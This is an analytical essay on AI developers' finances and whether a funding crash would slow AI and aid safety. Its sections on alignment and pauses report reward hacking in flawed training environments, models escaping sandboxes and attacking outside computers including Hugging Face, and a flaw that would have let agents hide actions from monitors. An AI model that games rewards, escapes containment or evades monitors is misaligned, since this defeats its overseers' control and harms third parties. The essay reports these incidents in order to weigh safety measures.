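OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising or retail business to support them. If investors and lenders stopped giving them money, they could rent only as much computing capacity as their customers paid for:

G = s × R / c

Here G is the number of gigawatts, R is yearly revenue, s is the share of revenue spent on computing, and c is the yearly cost of renting a gigawatt.

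An informal estimate from an online forum puts the yearly cost of a gigawatt of computing at $10–15 billion under a long contract and suggests that $100 billion of annual revenue would support about 5 gigawatts. At the middle of that range, 5 gigawatts would cost $62.5 billion a year, or 62.5% of the developer's revenue. The rest would have to pay for staff, sales and everything else.

Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion in October 2026. With the same assumptions, it could rent about 4.1 gigawatts, or from 3.4 to 5.1 depending on the price. OpenAI publishes no accounts, but if we assume its revenue is $70 billion, it could rent about 3.5 gigawatts.

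For Anthropic, that means a computing budget of about $51 billion a year. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will take up $37 billion of this once all the capacity is available. Spread over ten years, its total computing commitments would cost $80–90 billion a year, about as much as its annualised revenue. Anthropic therefore needs either much higher revenue or more outside money. The $131 billion it had on hand when it filed its prospectus would help, since that could rent an extra 2 gigawatts for five years.

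Relying on revenue alone would slow developers' research but not stop it. If the recent trend continues, each leading developer would want a single 5-gigawatt system for training in 2028. A developer with 4 gigawatts in total that used half for research would have 2 gigawatts for all its experiments and training. That would put it about eight months behind the trend, assuming the fourfold yearly growth OpenAI has recently achieved.

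The gap would then widen. If revenue doubled every year and each dollar bought 40% more computing power, the developer's computing power would grow 2.8-fold a year instead of fourfold. Faster revenue growth could close the gap, and probably would if new models let customers automate much more of their work.

Even this estimate assumes that the landlord can borrow. Building 4 gigawatts at $45 billion each costs $180 billion, which the landlord has to raise before the developer pays any rent. If Anthropic had to buy its own sites with its $51 billion a year, it could add only about one gigawatt a year, not counting the cost of running them.

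Anthropic is now a listed company, so American rules on share sales and disclosure apply to it directly. Private-credit terms also affect what it pays to lease chips. OpenAI can still sell shares privately to large investors without filing a public registration statement. OpenAI is more exposed through its suppliers, because Oracle and SB Energy need outside money to build the capacity they have promised it.

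### SpaceX and the companies that rent out computing

SpaceX funds its AI business with income from rockets and satellite internet, and with bonds, shares and leased chips. Its bonds and Oracle's are both rated BBB, which is investment grade, but they trade more like single-B bonds, which are well into junk territory, according to Matthew Rees of L&G Asset Management in UA.News' *Creditors scrutinize Big Tech’s AI debt more closely*. Bond-market conditions can therefore affect SpaceX much more than Microsoft, even though both have large businesses outside AI.

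SpaceX is also Anthropic's landlord, and would lose much of the rent it expects to earn if Anthropic could not pay. Lenders to SpaceX therefore have some stake in Anthropic's finances too.

Neoclouds and data-centre developers are the most exposed because they depend on bank loans, private credit and junk bonds. The neocloud Nebius failed to complete a sale of junk bonds in September, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP. In October it took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup instead, to pay for data centres and chips. A higher capital requirement on AI loans would have made that loan more expensive.

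Some Asian lenders have become more cautious too. SGGP reports that Singapore's OCBC is checking more carefully whether AI borrowers will have enough cash to repay, and that Korean banks are struggling to value chips as collateral. Japan's financial regulator has increased its supervision of data-centre lending.

### Gulf funds and Chinese lenders

Gulf governments finance AI at home and in the United States. State-controlled investors back Abu Dhabi's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns a stake in OpenAI, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic. These funds invest state wealth, much of it from oil and gas, so Western bank rules don't limit them. They could replace some of the lenders that withdraw from American projects, as long as their governments don't need the money at home.

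G42 and Humain have been limited more by permission to buy chips than by money. In November 2025 the US government let each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, which would draw less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

Chinese AI developers are funded in different ways. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and the fund's profits paid for its early models. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have large businesses to draw on, though Alibaba also sold about $3.2 billion of convertible bonds in September 2025, mostly to expand its cloud infrastructure. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

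Chinese state banks are another source. In January 2025 the Bank of China promised companies in the AI industry at least 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of financial support over five years. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, is now encouraging more credit for AI, software and service companies that have little collateral, according to the newspaper SGGP. Its report is second-hand and gives no amounts or interest rates, so the effect on lending is hard to judge. But the policy encourages lending to AI companies at a time when banks elsewhere are cautious.

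China belongs to the Basel Committee, so an international agreement on AI lending could in principle cover its banks, while a higher risk weight adopted only in the United States or Britain would not. More credit may help developers less in China than in America, because American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

Since January 2025 the United States has barred American investors, on national-security grounds, from many deals with Chinese companies that develop AI models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Because the rule is based on the model rather than the size of the company's debts, it is better aimed than a capital requirement. But it exempts publicly traded shares and doesn't stop a Chinese state bank or a profitable parent company from funding the same model.

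The table brings these funding sources together.

| Developer or supplier | Main sources of money | Measures that reach it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Earnings | Almost none |
| Alphabet, Amazon and Meta | Earnings and bonds, plus new shares for Alphabet | Bond-market conditions, weakly |
| Oracle | Earnings and heavy borrowing | Bond-market conditions |
| Anthropic | Revenue, shares and leased chips | Share-sale rules and private-credit terms |
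| OpenAI | Revenue and private share sales | Few, but lenders to its suppliers affect it |
| SpaceX | Rocket and satellite income, shares, bonds and leased chips | Bond-market conditions, private-credit terms and share-sale rules |
| Neoclouds and data-centre developers | Bank loans, private credit and junk bonds | Bank rules, bond-market conditions and private-credit terms |
| G42 and Humain | Gulf state wealth | Almost none |
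| DeepSeek | Hedge-fund profits, at least at first | Almost none |
| Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance | Earnings and some borrowing | Bond-market conditions, weakly |
| Z.ai and MiniMax | Shares and revenue | Hong Kong's share-sale rules |
| Chinese developers with state-bank loans | State banks | Chinese bank rules, which now encourage lending |

### How strong companies lend their credit to weak ones

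A weak company can borrow on a strong one's credit if the strong one guarantees its obligations. Google has guaranteed some of Fluidstack's leases, for example, and Broadcom has given a guarantee to some of Anthropic's lenders. Such guarantees can weaken a rule that makes banks hold more capital against AI loans, because international standards generally let a bank use the guarantor's risk weight for the part of a loan that an eligible guarantee covers. Suppose regulators set a 150% weight for AI loans but kept the proposed 65% for loans to strong companies. At a 12% capital ratio, a bank would need $1.8 billion of capital for a $10 billion loan to a neocloud. A full guarantee from Alphabet could reduce that to $0.78 billion. To prevent this, regulators would have to ignore such guarantees when setting capital requirements for AI loans, even though the guarantees make the loans safer.

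Suppliers can also lend to their customers. Suppose a chipmaker that can borrow at 5% sells a neocloud $10 billion of chips and lets it pay over five years. If the chipmaker charges only its own cost of borrowing, the neocloud pays about $2.3 billion a year. Volta Infrastructure had to pay more than 11% in October, and at 11% the neocloud would pay $2.7 billion a year. The chipmaker makes a sale, but it loses money if the neocloud fails. A bank rule would not cover the loan if the chipmaker raised the money in the bond market.

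Suppliers that own part of a customer have another reason to keep supporting it. Amazon made $53.4 billion of non-operating income in the June quarter, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon could lose both a large customer and much of the value of its stake. But paper gains provide no cash to buy chips, and they can reverse quickly. Alphabet lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the following quarter, partly because of SpaceX.

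SGGP reports that banks are now checking AI loans more carefully, even when companies such as Google guarantee them.

### The biggest borrowers need not be the most dangerous

Financial measures most affect the companies that rely most on outside money, regardless of what those companies do with their chips. Suppose two developers each spend $50 billion a year, but one raises 80% of it from outside and the other 10%. A measure that cut outside money by a quarter would take $10 billion from the first and $1.25 billion from the second. The second developer's share of their combined spending would rise from 50% to about 55%, even if its models were more dangerous.

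A tax on borrowing would hurt CoreWeave far more than Alphabet. CoreWeave relies heavily on lenders, but it mostly rents chips to others. Alphabet could finance itself for years, and in October it announced Gemini 4 Carbon, a model with advanced cybersecurity capabilities that it considers too risky to release widely and would at first give only to trusted defenders.

Debt is at best a rough guide to how dangerous a developer is. A supporter of financial measures could reply that debt itself makes a developer more dangerous, because a company with large bills has to earn money quickly and may release a model before it has finished testing it. That could well be true of some developers. But Anthropic, which has some of the largest computing commitments in the industry, delayed training a frontier model by more than a month to improve its security.

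## Whether a slowdown caused by money would make AI safer

A shortage of money might slow the most indebted companies rather than the most dangerous ones, but it could still make AI safer overall if researchers and legislators used the extra time well. However, developers under financial pressure might cut their safety work, and they could make up some of the lost time once lenders returned. Many people would also lose their savings or jobs in a crash bad enough to hold AI back for years.

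### What extra time could achieve

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, has had trouble keeping up with training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and earns rewards for completing them. By spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were building these environments faster than they could check them, and some let a model collect the reward without doing the task (reward hacking). In April Anthropic froze all changes to its environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

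To test the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated system for testing software) and attacked other organisations' computers. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

More time to check training environments for flaws could prevent serious failures. But a shortage of chips doesn't by itself stop staff from building flawed environments, and a company that has to save money might lay off some of the people who check them.

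Legislators could also use the time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If computing power grew more slowly, the models at the end of a two-year US Congress would be closer to the ones legislators studied at the beginning.

Slower growth would also mean fewer very large training runs, so evaluators could spend longer on each new model. That would not have prevented the break-ins of summer 2026, which happened while developers and outside evaluators were testing existing models.

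How useful the extra time is depends on why the money ran out. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a forum post, discusses the possibility that large language models never lead to human-level AI. In that case, investors would lose money because the technology disappointed, and the danger would be further away than many people feared.

But investors can also lose money on a technology that works. The same post points out that free models only months behind the leaders could hold down prices so much that developers made too little profit even if AI transformed the economy. An analysis on another forum lists more ordinary triggers, including a recession, higher interest rates or a single year in which AI revenue failed to double. It suggests that a halving of AI share prices might add a couple of years to forecasts of when AI will transform the economy. After such a crash, existing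 models would be as dangerous as before, though politicians might conclude otherwise. In 2026 models escaped their sandboxes, which is hard to reconcile with a stalled technology, so a crash of this kind is more likely than one caused by AI failing to improve.

### Politics after a crash

The months after a crash could be the best time to pass binding limits on AI, according to one forum post. Funding would dry up, the press would turn against AI companies, and their executives would be distracted and less influential. Environmentalists, artists, exploited workers and people fighting disinformation, who all have complaints about the industry, might join AI safety advocates and win limits on computing power, restrictions on the use of scraped data and stronger product liability. The author concedes that rules aimed at human-level AI would be harder to pass, because the public would have stopped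 believing in it. He or she later thought a crash less likely, because the incoming US administration had close ties to technology investors. Such ties could also protect the companies' influence after a crash.

Earlier crashes led to laws quickly. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts within days of WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002, and the Dodd-Frank Act 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Each law dealt mainly with what had visibly gone wrong, accounting fraud in 2002 and reckless finance in 2008. After a crash in AI lending, Congress would probably turn first to hidden debts and bank losses. But Dodd-Frank also contained rules on mine safety and conflict minerals, which had nothing to do with the financial crisis. Supporters of limits on AI could similarly try to add those limits to a finance bill.

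In *Bubble Politics*, Leicht expects a crash in AI shares to do more harm than good to safety policy. Most experts on frontier AI earned their credibility by predicting faster progress than others did. Policymakers would take a crash as proof that these experts had been wrong, even if the models kept improving. In his view, safety policy already lacks firm support from either the right, which dislikes regulation, or the left, which doubts that AI is advancing so fast. A crash would give both sides a reason to dismiss it, and populists could then push through cruder measures against technology companies.

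Leicht also expects policies that favour AI, such as faster permits and subsidies, to lose support. This would slow construction further, which supports the other side of the argument. He thinks a small crash could even help by separating the debate about AI policy from how well AI products are doing, as long as serious people kept their credibility. He advises anyone who has tied their reputation to rapid progress to keep quiet for a while.

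His argument was stronger when he wrote it, after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, because warnings about AI were then based mostly on forecasts. They are now based partly on break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted, which a fall in share prices would not disprove. But many politicians pay more attention to markets than to incident reports, so the warnings would still be likely to lose some credibility.

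Independent safety research would also lose funding, because many of its donors hold shares in AI companies. For example, if a donor's fortune is split evenly between AI shares that fall by 60% and other investments that fall by 20%, the donor loses 40% of the total. A slowdown that gave safety charities more time would therefore also leave them with less to spend.

### Safety work on a tight budget

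Safety work needs many of the same scarce resources as the rest of AI development. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI built a system to monitor its models during training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it monitors. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing for training and testing would pay about $2 billion more to monitor it all. A finance chief looking for savings would notice that expense, especially since cutting it would not reduce sales.

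A shortage of cash also makes waiting harder to afford. Anthropic takes in roughly $1.6 billion a week. If a new model would raise its revenue by 10%, four more weeks of testing would cost it about $600 million in lost sales. With more than $100 billion in hand, Anthropic could easily afford that. A developer with a loan payment due next month and no other way to make it might release the model without the extra testing.

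There seems to be no documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a frontier developer cutting safety work because it ran short of money. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several people in charge of safety or ethics had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. But OpenAI could still raise enormous sums at the time, so their departures are weak evidence of how a shortage of money would affect safety work.

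Other industries provide better evidence. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injury rates at American workplaces rose when companies had more debt or suddenly lost cash, and fell when cash unexpectedly came in. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable American airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, and that this was particularly true of smaller airlines.

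Employers and airlines pay for part of the harm they cause, through compensation and lost customers, but these companies still seem to have cut safety. AI developers would pay for only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so they have even less financial reason to protect safety budgets. However, a developer preparing to borrow or sell shares might improve its safety record to reassure investors.

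Easy money doesn't guarantee good safety work either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superhuman AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and said that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI was growing fast at the time and investors were eager to fund it, so tight credit didn't cause this problem, though it could make it worse.

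### How much of the delay would survive

A slowdown can create what AI researchers call an overhang, which is progress that builds up during the slowdown and that developers use all at once when it ends. Chips keep improving while developers cannot afford more of them, and researchers keep finding better training methods on the machines they already have.

If a developer's spending on computing stopped growing for two years and then returned to its old rate of growth, better chips would make up for part of the lost growth. Epoch AI found in 2023 that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.1 years, so after two years the same budget would buy about twice as much. At OpenAI's recent pace, the developer's computing power would otherwise have grown 16-fold. It would therefore have about an eighth of the computing power it would have had, which is a delay of about 18 months instead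 of two years.

In general, the delay that survives is

D = T × (1 − ln h / ln g)

where T is how long spending stays flat, h is how much computing power multiplies each year in the meantime, g is how much it normally multiplies, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the example, T is 2 years, h is 1.4 and g is 4.

Better training methods reduce the delay further. Epoch AI has estimated that each year they are worth about as much as tripling a developer's computing power. Combined with fourfold yearly growth in computing power, that makes normal progress twelvefold a year, and at that rate a developer closes an eightfold gap in ten months. The table shows how the delay changes with the assumptions.

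| What happens during and after two years of flat spending | Delay that survives |
|---|---|
| Chips improve by 40% a year and methods don't count | 18 months |
| Chips improve by only 20% a year, because chipmakers earn less | 21 months |
| Chips improve by 40% and methods keep tripling | 10 months |
| Chips improve by 40% and methods improve at half their usual pace | 15 months |
| Spending jumps back to its old path as soon as money returns | None, once the new sites are running |

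The fourth row is probably the most realistic. Researchers need computing power to test new methods, so a developer with fewer chips than planned would find improvements more slowly. The calculation also treats better methods as a perfect substitute for more chips, so it probably understates the remaining delay.

The case in the last row would be the most dangerous. If spending returned to its old path within a year, computing power would grow about 33-fold in that year instead of fourfold, and evaluators would have little time to study the intermediate models. But by then the old path would require about 23 times the original spending, and chip factories that had received flat orders for two years could not suddenly supply that many chips. A developer is more likely to catch up only partly, and over several years. The old path may also have been unaffordable from the start. If computing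 power would have grown only 2.5-fold a year without the crash, 15 months of the delay would remain even if only chips improved.

A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* reaches a similar result with a different argument. The commenter expects the largest models of about 2031 to use 200–400 times as much computing power as those available in late 2025, and thinks a burst bubble might cut this to a third. At that rate of growth, the cut would amount to a delay of about a year. A survivor such as Google could also choose from the failed companies' researchers and nearly finished sites.

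A lasting limit on computing power would have a much larger effect. If dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in five years, and computing power permanently stopped growing while the efficiency of methods kept tripling, the same progress would take about 11 years. Some supporters of an unplanned slowdown therefore value it mainly as a chance to enact such a limit.

### Pauses that developers chose

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. One pause was Anthropic's freeze in April, and three others came after security failures.

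| Pause | Trigger | Work done in the meantime | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April: a month without changes to RL environments | Staff could not check environments fast enough, and some training had used models' private reasoning by accident | Rebuilt the checking system and repaired environments | Each repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, summer: two weeks without RL training on the latest models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that its Astra model had critical hacking abilities | Isolated risky work from the internet and extended monitoring | Training resumed under stricter controls |
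| Anthropic, summer: several weeks without the riskier RL environments | Claude models had entered real computer systems during tests | Built software that detects and blocks escape attempts | Most training resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review |
| OpenAI, September: 11 days without training its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Had teams of AI agents try to escape, then repaired the flaws they found | Training resumed on 1 October |

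The pauses were short, but both companies used them for specific repairs. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the live internet. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also helped people with no connection to OpenAI.

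Some restrictions lasted longer. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work.

If OpenAI had lost access to new loans in September instead, the research model would have kept training on the chips OpenAI already had, with the configuration error still in place. A credit squeeze begins when investors become nervous, possibly for reasons unrelated to a dangerous model. It ends when they regain confidence, and lenders don't have to check first whether anyone has repaired the sandboxes.

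The developers' own pauses are open to some of the same criticism. Each company decided when to stop, what to repair and when it was ready to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. A company can also end its pause early if a rival gets ahead. Axios says market pressure will help decide how long such efforts last.

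Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing AI means developers taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. By that definition, a two-year credit squeeze would not count as pacing if no developer met the standard, though an 11-day pause in which developers met it would.

Many people inside the companies want something more reliable than voluntary pauses. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) preserves a list of 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, on a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. Anthropic said in August that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Lawfulness matters because competitors who agree to slow down could face the kind of antitrust complaint that helped break up the climate alliances.

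In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. The evaluators could supply the inspection that the pauses of 2026 mostly lacked. Coordination between companies is harder to achieve, and a credit squeeze could help or hinder it. Developers that can't afford to race might welcome an agreement to slow down, while richer ones might see a chance to pull ahead.

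### What a crash would cost everyone else

A deliberate pause hurts the developer, its investors and its customers, but a crash would also hurt people who have never used AI. In July 2026 the Bank of England published a hypothetical scenario in which investors lose faith in how productive and profitable AI will be. US shares fall by 45% over six quarters, and the spreads that companies pay on their debt rise by 350 basis points. British output ends up 2.2 percentage points lower, even though few of the largest AI companies are British.

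Britain's economy produces about £3 trillion a year, so the loss is roughly £66 billion, or nearly £1,000 per person. About half comes from more expensive credit and about 36% from lower share prices. A company that had to replace a £100 million loan would pay £3.5 million more in interest each year, whether it made furniture or computer chips. That increase is about three times what data-centre projects faced in the autumn of 2026.

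Savers would bear much of the loss in share prices. AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, compared with a quarter in 2022. If US shares fell by 45%, a pension fund with half its money in them would lose 22.5% of its total value. The shares would then have to rise by 82% to return to their old price. A 64-year-old worker would have less time than a 30-year-old to wait for that recovery, and might have to retire on less.

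The Bank left effects on the labour market for later research, so it didn't estimate how many people would lose their jobs. As a rule of thumb, unemployment rises by about half a percentage point for each 1% fall in output. In Britain that would mean roughly 400,000 jobs lost. Electricians and builders who work on data centres would be among the first affected, more so in the United States than in Britain.

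British banks should survive such a crash, because they have already passed harsher tests. In the 2025 test, unemployment doubled and the economy shrank by 5%, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The scenario also assumes that the markets for British and American government debt keep working normally. If they didn't, the damage could be greater, and governments would have less money for everything, including the public institutes that test AI models.

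The squeeze of late 2026 had done far less damage than the scenario describes. Major share indices fell by about 4–6% in the three months before the Bank's November report, and Milliken and Seers say the effects on other markets had been limited so far. But the squeeze also had no visible effect on frontier training. A longer delay would probably need a deeper crash, because the richest developers can pay for so much themselves.

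Some people would accept even the Bank's scenario in exchange for a delay. If an extra year reduced the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, which outweighs any plausible recession. This argument depends on whether the delay would make extinction less likely. If developers responded to the crash by switching off monitoring and releasing models early, the risk could rise instead, and pensioners would still have lost money.
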